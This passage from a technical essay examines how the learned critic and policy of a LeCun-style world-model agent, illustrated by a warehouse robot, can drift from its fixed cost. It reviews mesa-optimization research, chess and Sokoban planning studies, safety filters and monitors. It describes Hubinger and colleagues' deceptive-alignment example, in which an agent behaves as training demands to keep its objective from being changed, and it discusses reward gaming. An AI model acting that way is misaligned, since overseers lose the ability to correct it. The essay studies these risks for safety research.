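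Rescoring the records changes their costs but not what the robot did. If the robot always went south, its records from the junction contain the 12-point detour and no trip up the north aisle. A critic fitted to the totals of those trips will forecast a cost of 12 when the best possible cost is now 0. The world model can supply the missing trips by simulating the north aisle from the stored junction, but only as accurately as it can predict an aisle the robot hardly ever entered.

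The stored states must also contain what the new cost measures. If the designers add a term for crushed boxes, old states may not record the condition of the boxes. LeCun's configurator makes such gaps more likely, because it might have perception leave water out of the state during crate deliveries, when u₃ is zero. When u₃ goes back up, the wet-floor cost computed from those states would be 0 even for a flooded aisle.

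A critic inferred from expert behaviour has no written cost function to rescore with, so it has to learn the new preferences from the experts. The policy needs new actions rather than new costs, so the planner has to replan from the stored states after the critic has been retrained. Bootstrapped MPC already replans from some stored states during training, which suggests that this is practical.

Rescoring also does not remove proxies. If every wet aisle in memory has a yellow sign, doubling u₃ doubles the labels for every aisle with a sign. A critic that used to add 50 points for a forgotten sign in a dry ten-metre aisle will then add 100.

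## Whether a critic or a policy can contain a planner of its own

Suppose the warehouse robot's distilled policy has learned to avoid yellow signs. This may be a simple habit, with a patch of yellow in the camera image making the robot turn left into the next aisle. Or the policy network may work out several routes internally before each action and pick one without a sign. Staff could test for the difference by stacking pallets across the usual detour. Habit would still turn the robot left, toward the pallets, while a network that searches could send it two aisles over, along a route that appears nowhere in its records.

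A policy that has only learned habits tends to fail clumsily in new surroundings, whereas one that runs its own search can find new ways to reach the wrong goal. This difference matters most in reactive mode, where the robot moves before the fixed cost has scored its route.

### When training produces an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, so it isn't an optimizer. LeCun's planner is an optimizer by design, and so is the training algorithm, which searches for good weights. If training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the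 mesa-objective.

Training selects a network for its outputs, so if the network contains a planner, that planner's objective (the mesa-objective) can be anything that gave good outputs in training. In LeCun's agent, training selects the critic for accurate forecasts and the policy for matching the planner's actions. A critic might therefore search through routes to predict which one the robot will take, and a policy might search for the action the planner would choose.

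Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when a search is worth having. Training has a total amount of optimization P to spend on N situations, each of which needs its own solution. It can tune the network's habits, or it can build a search that contributes x in every situation and takes f(x) to build. The best x is the one that maximizes:

(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose it takes 50 units of training to build search that adds 1 unit of optimization to every situation. Using those 50 units to train habits instead would add 5 units to each situation if there are 10 situations, but only 0.05 if there are 1,000. Search therefore adds more when there are more than 50 situations. A robot meant for any warehouse would probably face that many, but one that works in a single building may never do so.

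Other conditions also favour a hidden search. One is pressure toward compact solutions, since a rule for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze. Large networks and networks that can store intermediate results are more likely to contain one too. Narrow tasks, limits on computing time and a search that designers have already built in all work against it. These conditions apply differently to the agent's trained parts:

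| Condition | Critic | One-pass policy | Policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks (favour search) | Present if the best routes differ between buildings | Present for the same reason | Present for the same reason |
| Stored intermediate results (favour search) | Absent, as each forecast starts afresh | Absent, as each action starts afresh | Present if the policy can write to the memory |
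| Limited computing time (works against search) | Strong, as the planner needs a forecast for every candidate plan | Strong, as the policy has to be fast | Weaker, as the work can be spread over several steps |
| Built-in search (works against search) | Partial, as the planner stops at the horizon | Absent in reactive mode | Absent in reactive mode |

The last row poses a difficulty for LeCun's design. A built-in planner reduces the training pressure on the other parts to develop a search, but distillation restores some of that pressure because it trains the policy to produce the planner's answers without the planner.

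LeCun describes a reactive mode in which an action comes from perception and "a possible short-term memory access" (reproduced in lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, 2024). The memory is mainly a record of states and costs, so a policy that can only read it learns about the past. If the policy can also write to the memory, it could save a half-finished plan and continue it at the next step.

Limits on computing time make a hidden search less likely, but if one arises anyway, they make it more likely to use a proxy. Checking a route for yellow signs, for example, takes less computation than working out its long-run fixed cost. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a child who avoids stubbing a toe because it hurts. If evolution had given the child only the goal of reproducing, the child would have to work out that an injury might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing 20 years later.

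They also discuss a system much like LeCun's, in which a hard-coded search uses a network trained to predict reward. Training rewards the network for accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one would have led to good behaviour. This removes some causes of a wrong objective, but it doesn't determine what the network predicts in unfamiliar situations, which is the weakness yellow signs expose in the critic.

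### What deception would further require

Hubinger and colleagues' most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer behaves as its training demands only to keep its own objective from being changed. In their toy example, an agent's objective is to reach corner B of a grid as often as possible, but its training rewards reaching corner A. The agent makes five runs, and training can change its objective only after the first and second. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once, whereas if it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three.

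For this strategy, the agent must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its weights and a model of what training selects for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because the agent can stop it.

The warehouse critic is unlikely to contain a planner. Its loss compares a forecast with a cost, so training doesn't reward it for giving up accuracy now to gain influence after an update. Its input describes aisles and batteries, which reveal little about how it is trained. The one-pass policy has the same limitations, since its loss compares single actions with the planner's. A policy with memory could carry information from one run to the next if the designers didn't clear the memory, but training it to copy the planner still doesn't reward it for developing an objective that spans several runs.

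A more general agent could meet the second condition more easily. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a system that reads about current AI in order to forecast technology shares. Whether such an agent met the third condition might depend on whether its designers planned to freeze its weights, because an agent that keeps learning throughout deployment has less reason to expect modification to end. The chess and Sokoban experiments below test for planning, not for these conditions.

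### The case that a policy only recalls solutions

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives a reason to doubt that a distilled policy searches at all. A direct optimizer searches for the best answer to its current problem, as a planner does when it scores particular routes, while an amortized optimizer learns a mapping from problems to solutions. A commentary on the post, *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, adds that some direct optimizer has usually produced the solutions that the mapping imitates. Distillation fits this description, since the policy learns to imitate the planner's solutions.

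On this view, a policy that has copied the planner's routes through 1,000 aisles handles a new aisle by blending the routes it learned for the most similar ones. It never compares two routes, so it can't discover a way of avoiding yellow signs very different from anything the planner did. If that is right, researchers should find no future moves represented inside such a network, and giving it more time to compute shouldn't help.

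But Millidge's distinction describes how a network learns, which doesn't determine what it computes after training. If the best move depends on what happens three moves later, the most accurate mapping from positions to moves may look three moves ahead. Some alignment researchers raise this objection to the claim that direct optimization needs loops or repeated steps. They point out that even networks that run once from input to output can represent a very wide range of algorithms.

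### Looking ahead in a single pass

The chess program Leela Chess Zero provides a close test, because its policy network is a distilled policy. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version that had learned from games in which an earlier version chose its moves by tree search. They ran the network without search. It is at least as strong as the network that Ruoss and colleagues distilled from Stockfish.

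The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network they were studying solved but a weaker one didn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. The researchers looked for signs that the network already represented the player's second move when it chose the first.

To test whether a chess network represents later moves, researchers ran it on a puzzle and replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. In one of the middle layers, replacing the numbers for the square where the later move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. This was more than three times the average effect for the most sensitive of the ordinary squares.

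The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Switching off that connection, one number among about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than 10% of puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the square where the later move would land from the network's internal numbers. It was correct in 92% of puzzles, against 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

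This is good evidence that the network looks ahead to the player's next move, at least in difficult tactical positions. It isn't evidence of a full search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, though this behavior varies greatly with the position.

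The look-ahead seems to be aimed at winning, but this is hard to judge because Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles the network solved, which excluded any where it looked ahead toward something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles that the network "forgets", where the correct move has some support inside the network but the network doesn't choose it. In these cases, learned habits about which moves are usually good override the look-ahead. A distilled policy can therefore contain a working look-ahead and still act out of habit, so finding look-ahead in the warehouse robot wouldn't prove that the look-ahead caused a particular detour.

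### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Plans are easier to see in Sokoban because they trace paths across the board. The agent must push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. In 2019, DeepMind researchers introduced a recurrent network for such tasks, which carries internal numbers from one step to the next. They trained it by rewarding its results, without giving it a world model or a planner. Under Millidge's distinction, this would count as amortized optimization.

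Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that such a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Together, the probes' predictions traced routes from boxes to targets, often before the agent had moved. The network extended these routes from both ends and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

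The researchers tested whether these plans cause the agent's behaviour by building levels with a short route and a long one, then changing the network's internal numbers to favour the long one. When they changed its last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials. The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that only recalls solutions.

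Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Its plan grew faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. The agent had learned to take extra steps to gain computing time, despite the penalty. A reactive robot that circles at a junction before choosing an aisle might be doing the same.

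Both teams also found evidence of plans in a Sokoban agent whose network keeps no memory from one step to the next. Like the chess results, this finding means we can't assume that a one-pass policy does no planning, though memory gives a network more time to plan.

### What the hidden planner was planning for

In 2024, researchers looked for a value attached to each Sokoban plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't choose between plans by comparing their values. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by a partly overlapping team, revised that account. It identified the groups of internal numbers that store the plan. Each group covers the whole board and represents one direction, and a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from there.

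The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle produces negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it. Where two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased what 59 of these groups had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 other groups reduced it by 10.5%. Strengthening the weights that extend paths also enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

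The plans served the trained goal of getting boxes onto targets, but not the whole reward. The strength of a path doesn't reflect the 0.1-point penalty for each step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because a short path connects the box to its target sooner and suppresses the rival path. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The error is minor, since ten needless steps lose 1 point and finishing a level earns 10. But it shows that a network can leave out part of its reward and still perform well because something else usually makes up for the omission.

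They conclude that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist. The agent clearly makes plans and chooses between them, but it is less clear that it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The agent's preferences are spread between the strength of the paths and how fast they grow, and no single part of the network scores a finished plan.

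The agent's critic seems to depend on the same plan. It shares most of its network with the policy, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably forecasts reward by counting the squares on the planned paths. If so, the critic doesn't check the plan independently. In a warehouse robot built this way, the critic could produce a confident forecast from a plan that led to the wrong bay.

### Byrnes and a commenter on hidden planners

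In the comments on *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reader argued with Byrnes about how much hidden planners matter. Byrnes thinks the main danger is that the ordinary planner will find and carry out a harmful plan that the critic scores well. He considers hidden planners, such as a complete planning agent inside the world model, a more exotic problem that is "quite unlikely" in agents with a separate world model and critic, and he thinks designers can deal with them effectively. He adds that much depends on the details of the system.

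A commenter thinks the labels "actor" and "critic" are misleading, because each part can probably model the world and plan to some extent. Byrnes replied that he could call the reward function "function #5829" and the value function "function #6241" and still explain step by step how the agent goes wrong. He finds it useful that the world model and the critic are separate, because designers know where each part is stored, what it does and how it is updated.

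The commenter accepted that some versions of a planner inside the world model are unlikely, but argued that planning inside the critic is different, as is evaluation inside the policy. Each is trained to approximate something defined by the other. In a simple agent with a critic and a policy, this means:

TC(s) ≈ the long-run cost from s if the agent follows A

A(s) ≈ the action that leads to the lowest IC(s′) + γ·TC(s′)

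Here s′ is the state that the action leads to. The critic has to account for the route the policy will choose in order to forecast the cost from a junction, and the policy has to account for what the critic would forecast for each aisle in order to choose well. LeCun's agent has a longer version of this loop, because the policy copies a planner that uses the critic, and the critic learns from records of what the agent did.

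Neither definition requires planning. In a warehouse with 500 squares, a table with one cost and one action for each square could satisfy both equations exactly, and looking up an entry involves no search. Planning becomes useful when the agent meets too many layouts to store an answer for each. The commenter's argument is therefore strongest for the varied tasks that also favour search in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model.

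For such tasks, the experiments support the commenter's claim. Leela's policy learned to look ahead by copying a search, and the Sokoban agent learned to plan without a search to copy. The Sokoban critic may also use the plan to make its forecasts. But chess and Sokoban reward planning unusually strongly, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. The experiments also don't contradict Byrnes about his own example, since none of them examined the inside of a separate world model or found a complete agent with long-term goals of its own.

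The commenter also lists two failures that can happen without a hidden planner. The critic may not learn to estimate future cost well, and the policy may not learn to do what the critic scores best. Both happened in the CoinRun agent, whose critic favoured the wall while its policy ran past it.

Byrnes is probably right about planning mode, because a built-in planner that can compare thousands of routes will usually exploit a wrong critic more effectively than a small search inside the critic could. In reactive mode, no built-in planner is running, so a search inside the policy could make the robot much better at pursuing a proxy.

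The chess and Sokoban studies show planning but didn't separate the trained goal from a proxy. The CoinRun study did separate them, but it didn't show that the agent planned. Researchers could combine the experiments by training a Sokoban agent on levels where every target is next to a red wall, then moving the targets away from the walls. If the agent still pushed boxes to the red walls, researchers could read its internal paths to see whether it had planned routes there or was only repeating familiar pushes.

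## Ways to keep the learned parts tied to the fixed cost

Pessimistic critics, more varied training and rescored records make an agent's learned parts less likely to be wrong. Designers can also limit the harm from any remaining errors without knowing whether the policy plans internally or only follows habits.

### A policy that only proposes

In the simplest design, the policy only suggests plans and the agent picks the one with the best score, as in WARP-JEPA. Unlike WARP-JEPA's score, this one includes the fixed cost of every simulated state.

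*World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent of this kind. At each decision, a learned world model simulates the next k steps under each of several frozen policies. A value function scores each simulation, and the agent follows the best-scoring policy for k steps, then compares them again. The value function is also trained, so the final decision still depends on a learned part. To tie this agent to a fixed cost, its designers would have to score the simulated steps with a written function and use the trained one only for what comes after those steps.

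The planner can choose only from its list. If the policy suggests the dry aisle behind a forgotten sign 1% of the time, a list of 32 independent suggestions will include that aisle only slightly more than a quarter of the time. Designers can easily fix this by reserving one place on the list for the shortest route on the warehouse map.

The critic still affects the choice of plan through its forecast for everything beyond the horizon, but designers can cap that influence. If they clip every forecast to between 0 and 40 points, at a ten-step horizon with γ = 0.99 the critic can shift the comparison between two plans by at most 36 points. A simulated collision adds more than 90 even after discounting, so the critic alone can never outweigh it. However, clipping loses the planner some foresight, because an aisle with eight wet metres and an aisle with a certain collision at the far end both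 get a forecast of 40.

This design also gives up reactive mode, since every proposal has to wait for the agent's only world model.

### Hard limits on the next action

A robot that keeps its reactive mode can check each action just before carrying it out by simulating it with the world model and scoring the result with the cost module. Simply adding this score to the plan's other costs would let the robot favor squeezing past a worker, despite a predicted collision cost of 100 points, if the critic predicts that doing so will reduce later costs by 120 points. A hard limit on the score would rule out the plan regardless of any later reduction.

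Control engineers call a component that enforces such limits a safety filter. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed one that works with any policy. At every step it solves a small planning problem:

minimize ||a[0] − A(s[0])||

subject to:

- s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])
- every state and action stays within the limits
- s[N] lies in a known safe set

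The safe set contains states from which a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For the warehouse robot, one such state is standing still away from traffic. Suppose the policy wants to take a corner at full speed. The filter looks for a continuation that begins with that action and brings the robot to rest without touching anything. If it finds one, the robot takes the corner at full speed. Otherwise the filter substitutes the most similar action that has a safe continuation, perhaps a slower turn. If a later search finds no safe continuation for any action, the robot carries out the rest of its last successful plan, which ends with the robot at rest.

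Looking several steps ahead is necessary because a robot can be within its limits and already doomed. At full speed a metre from a shelf, it hasn't hit anything yet. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, compare the main ways to rule out such states:

| Method | How it identifies safe actions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Computes in advance every state from which the machine can stay within its limits | The computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state |
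| Control barrier function | Uses a formula for the safety margin and lets each action reduce the margin only gradually | Such a formula is hard to find for complicated machines |
| Predictive safety filter | Searches for a safe continuation at every step | The robot has to solve an optimization problem while it moves |
| Model predictive shielding | Simulates the action followed by a fixed backup, such as braking | It rejects actions that a cleverer backup could have made safe |

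With 100 grid values per quantity, the first method must cover 100 million states for four quantities and 10 quadrillion for eight. Shielding probably suits the warehouse robot best, because braking is a good backup on a flat floor.

A weaker option is to cap the average safety cost, but a cap of 1 point per trip permits a 100-point collision every hundred trips. Another is to use a penalty large enough to act as a limit. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems a sufficiently large linear penalty gives the same plan as a hard limit whenever some plan satisfies the limit. LeCun's added cost terms could work this way if the collision weight exceeded any benefit the critic could predict and the configurator could not lower that weight. But routes around shelves don't form a convex problem, so the result isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

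All of these filters depend on a model of the machine. Wabersich and Zeilinger first assume an exact model, then allow for error by keeping a tube of possible paths within the limits. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the assumptions can make the filter fail, and they add a procedure for returning to states where it works. A learned world model makes errors more likely. According to *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), unfamiliar actions can produce imagined transitions that never happen in reality, and a safety policy trained on them can exploit the errors and overestimate how safe it is. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes and becomes more conservative as the errors grow.

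### A block that the world model left out

A filter can also fail because its input doesn't show the hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze and a JEPA world model that LeCun helped to develop. A planner steered a ball to a goal past a block that appeared in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Each filter was a small trained classifier that predicted whether an action would end in a contact, and the ball braked when the filter rejected an action. The researchers set every filter's threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

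They then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. A filter that used the world model's representation gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. The block was visible in the encoder's input images, but the encoder left it out of the representation. A filter with its own encoder, trained only on safety labels, told the scenes apart in 86% of pairs. It also rejected 16% of safe actions, compared with 30% for the filter that used the world model's representation.

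The difference mattered once the planner was running:

| What the filter reads | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending at a wall | Runs ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| The world model's representation | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| The same, with safety labels added to the world model's training | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| A separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| The simulator's true state | 74% | 3% | 0% |

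These results come from one maze and one world model, but they expose a problem for any cost computed from learned representations. LeCun's collision term would also have missed the block if it had been computed from this representation, however carefully its formula was written. The 2% figure also holds only for actions like the random ones in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work, and a planner that searches for low scores may well find actions that the filter wrongly accepts.

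Even a perfect filter would let the robot detour around yellow signs, because no limit forbids a detour. The limits don't forbid wet floor either, since driving through a puddle is sometimes the best choice. Filters suit harms that designers want to rule out in all circumstances, but most of the learned values in the warehouse concern choices between permitted routes.

### Returning to planning when in doubt

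Another design uses the policy for routine work and plans only when there is reason to doubt the policy. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a switch to choose between the two. Their reactive policy is an ensemble of networks, and disagreement between the networks gives an uncertainty score. For continuous actions, this score is the variance between their outputs, summed over the action's dimensions. The switch receives the score, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a short history of all three. It doesn't receive the state itself, because that would make it unreliable in unfamiliar states, as the policy is.

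At each decision, the switch picks either one reactive step or a plan of some length k. Each step takes one unit of time, and planning k steps adds αk units. In navigation and motion-planning tests, the switch reached goals sooner than an agent that always reacted or one that always planned. When the policy improved during training, the switch moved towards fully reactive control.

That saves time but removes the check. Like critics trained on the same records, networks trained on the same detours will agree at a forgotten sign, so the policy will keep choosing the actions. The switch is also trained, with its own objective. In these tests the objective was to save time, which wouldn't favor planning when the fastest route was wet. Labiosa and Hanna also assume that the planner finds good actions in every state, which isn't guaranteed when the planner uses a learned world model and critic.

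Random checks don't depend on uncertainty, but they are slow to catch mistakes. Suppose the robot plans at one junction in 20, chosen at random, and the sign causes a mistake at one junction in 200. The robot then passes 4,000 junctions, on average, before a check catches a mistake.

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a learned value to decide when to plan. The value estimates from the current state how close the policy is to finishing its task. When the estimate shows a loss of progress, a planner searches a small world model for a short correction, then returns control to the policy. This raised success on ten simulated manipulation tasks from 72.6% to 81.5%, and on a real robot arm from 40% to 60%. A planning cycle on the arm took 108 milliseconds, in which a warehouse robot moving at two metres a second would travel about 22 centimetres.

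The same learned value triggers interruptions of the policy and scores the corrections. If it wrongly rated yellow signs as bad, it would interrupt a policy that was correctly driving past one and then select the detour. An agent with a written cost would be safer if a learned part triggered the interruption and the fixed cost scored as much of the correction as the planner can simulate.

### Inspecting the critic

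Researchers could also inspect the ranking behind an agent's actions, rather than only catching particular actions with run-time checks. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, by Byrnes, sees value in knowing where the critic is stored and what it does. If researchers could read the critic well enough, Byrnes argues, they could compare the agent's motivations directly with what the designers intended. The fixed cost would then not have to be perfect, because people could notice that the critic had learned something undesirable whether or not the cost function penalized it.

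Byrnes had already proposed going one step further, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). Researchers would find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent and edit the critic so that the agent strongly wanted it. The main difficulty, which Byrnes raises in the post, is that the activity researchers find might stand for a person saying the words "human flourishing" rather than for human flourishing itself. By 2025 he had become more pessimistic about the plan.

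This difficulty is milder in the warehouse. Researchers might find a group of numbers in the critic that rises whenever a yellow sign is in view, and confirm that switching it off lowers the forecast. But in the robot's records, the group could equally stand for yellow, signs, cleaners at work or a floor that is about to be wet. Researchers can use inspection to choose scenes that separate these possibilities, but they still have to stage those scenes to tell which is right. They would also have to repeat the work after retraining. Even if the critic doesn't respond to yellow itself, the policy may have learned to avoid yellow in reactive mode.

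### Leventov's slower agent

In the comments on his post about LeCun's architecture, Byrnes wondered how an immutable cost could keep its meaning if the representations it takes as input keep changing. Roman Leventov, who has proposed several modifications of LeCun's design, replied that immutability is a matter of degree, and that an "immutable" module is one that learns very slowly, through engineers' decisions between versions. The world model could learn slowly too, so that the critic, any oversight modules and people's understanding of the agent could keep up with it. Leventov thinks the highest levels of the world model might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years.

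With a frozen encoder, the warehouse robot could keep using its old records, and an old inspection of its critic would stay valid. But the robot would adapt slowly to anything its encoder can't represent, such as a new type of floor. A critic that learns slowly would also take longer to unlearn mistakes, such as a link between yellow signs and high costs.

Leventov also wants to add modules that monitor the others. One set of networks would translate the world model's states into readable text, although he doesn't know how to train them alongside the critic. An "altruism controller" would record how much of a plan's score usually comes from terms that serve people and how much from terms such as energy or resources. An unusual mix would trigger new planning at a higher level or a change in the actor's settings. Leventov accepts that this controller could fail or that the robot could tamper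 with it.

A similar record would be useful in the warehouse. Suppose the critic normally accounts for about 5 points of the winning route's lead. At a forgotten sign, a detour has a fixed cost 12 points higher than the direct route's, but it wins because the critic adds 50 points to the direct route. A monitor could easily flag this, but it would also flag a sensible detour around a real hazard beyond the horizon, so somebody would have to review each case.

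*Aligning an H-JEPA agent*, a later proposal, trains the policies on plans that a language-model system drafts, criticizes and refines. The rejected drafts are negative examples, meant to keep the policies from learning to attach good-sounding explanations to arbitrary plans. The agent would permanently depend on a powerful language model, and its policies would reflect that model's trained dispositions, which the fixed cost was supposed to replace.

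### A test routine for the warehouse robot

Whatever design they choose, the designers need to measure how far the learned parts have drifted from the fixed cost. Suppose they build four test aisles, each ten metres long, with every combination of water and signs and with the floor clearly visible. They record the critic's forecast just inside each aisle, where the robot can no longer turn off, and compare it with the fixed cost the robot then incurs. (All the figures here are invented, and discounting is left out.)

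| Aisle | In training? | Average realized cost | Critic's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no sign | Yes | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Wet, sign | Yes | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| Dry, sign | No | 0 | 41 | +41 |
| Wet, no sign | No | 50 | 12 | −38 |

The average error over the four aisles is only 1 point, because the two large errors nearly cancel. The average size of an error is 1.5 points in the familiar aisles and 39.5 in the unfamiliar ones. The designers should therefore report the size of the errors separately for familiar and unfamiliar states, and check whether the critic ranks the aisles correctly. Here it scores the wet aisle without a sign above the dry aisle with one.

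Comparing the same four numbers separates the proxy from the real cost. Adding a sign raises the forecast by 39 points on a dry floor and 37 on a wet one, an average of 38. Adding water raises it by 10 points without a sign and 8 with one, an average of 9. The true effects are 0 for the sign and 50 for the water.

Next, the designers run the policy and the planner from the same 1,000 simulated junctions and let each complete its route. Suppose they choose different routes at 60 junctions:

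| Result of the disagreement | Junctions | Extra fixed cost of the policy's route, per junction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes cost about the same | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The policy's route is wetter or longer | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| The policy's route ends in a collision | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| The planner's route is worse | 6 | −30 | −180 |

The 6% disagreement rate is not very informative by itself, since two-thirds of the disagreements don't raise the fixed cost and two junctions account for almost half of the policy's excess cost. The planner did worse at six junctions, which suggests an error in the critic, the world model or the search. The designers can find out which by replacing them with exact versions. Agreement at the other 940 junctions doesn't show that either part is sound, because the policy may have copied the planner's proxy. The designers should test both in the four aisles.

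Finally, the designers set the wet-floor weight in the cost to zero, let training continue, and count needless 12-point detours. Suppose one trip in ten passes a junction where the old habit would cause such a detour. If planning mode recovers after 300 trips and reactive mode after 900, the detours add up to about 360 points in planning mode and 1,080 in reactive mode. The designers should also test raising the weight, which is the more dangerous change. Then they should restore the original weight and repeat the test in the four aisles, because a critic that takes the weights as input can retain its proxy without showing it while the weight is zero.

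Passing the routine would be good evidence about the proxies it tests, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. If the robot completes 300 test trips without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which is an average loss of 1 point per trip.

### When the fixed cost is the part that is wrong

The routine treats the fixed cost as the correct answer, even when that cost fails to register some collisions. Suppose the collision term reads a force sensor on the front bumper and the robot has no sensor at the back. Early in training, the critic has learned from front collisions that hitting anything is costly. Reversing out of a loading bay saves 3 points of battery cost but has a 10% chance of hitting a shelf, so the critic adds 10 points and the robot turns around first. The records of reversing never include a collision cost, so as they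 accumulate, the critic's forecast falls to 0 and the robot starts backing into shelves. The routine would have marked the critic as wrong until its forecast fell, and as right afterwards.

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, calls this over-sculpting. He considers agents with two learning processes, one that learns how the world works and one that adjusts the agent's desires until they match the reward function. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward function, including its mistakes. On this view, goal misgeneralization happens when training fails to correct a desire, and specification gaming, the exploitation of errors in the reward, happens when the corrections make the desire worse.

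Designers could stop the critic's training early, but Byrnes thinks this is too crude because it works only if the agent learns the intended desire before the unintended one. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people's annoyance follows directly from catching it. The warehouse critic happened to learn the better rule first, but it could just as well have learned about front bumpers from the start.

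He finds selective pauses more promising and thinks human compassion may work partly in this way. He hypothesizes that people learn what is good and bad in dealing with others while those others are present. When the others are absent, the brain keeps applying these reactions but stops updating them, so people don't gradually learn that betraying an absent friend is fine. In the warehouse, this would mean training the critic's collision forecasts only on contacts at the front and still using them at the back. Designers who knew about the blind spot would buy a second sensor, so selective pauses are more useful for harms that nobody can measure everywhere, such as distress in people the robot can't see.

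Pausing the critic's learning can make what the agent ends up wanting depend on the order of its training or even on a random seed. Byrnes considers this a smaller problem than the fact that features that occurred together in training may not occur together in new situations. For example, a robot whose critic was frozen while it treated all contact as costly may refuse to push through plastic curtains in a doorway. People in an unfamiliar moral situation can consult their social instincts again, but an agent with a frozen concept has nothing comparable.

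In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes a way to build some of this generalization into the reward. An animal's brain can have a built-in detector for a spider in view, but not for a spider known to be nearby and out of sight. If only the value function generalizes from the visible spider to the hidden one, the animal soon learns that closing its eyes makes things better. The fear lasts if a trained predictor also sends a real penalty whenever the animal thinks a spider is near. Byrnes notes that such an agent tends to pursue a diffuse mixture of things resembling the original reward, which is another form of under-sculpting. For LeCun's agent, this approach would mean putting a trained part inside the cost module, which gives up some of the clarity that made a written cost attractive.

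None of this yields a finished design. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes treats the right reward function as an open question, and his programme has unsolved problems. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) discusses three risks: the agent may care about the wrong group of beings, motives such as honesty may depend on a balance of power that a superintelligence would upset, and long-term goals may eventually crowd those motives out.

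The case for tying the critic closely to the cost is strongest when sensors can measure the harm. Designers who discover that a rear sensor is missing can install it, correct the cost function and retrain the critic. Until then, a critic that tracks the cost closely at least makes the mistake easy to trace. For an agent whose cost includes people's pain or joy, a close match may do more harm than a loose one. In either case, when the critic's forecast and the cost disagree, the designers should work out which is wrong before retraining anything.

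### Compared with a language model

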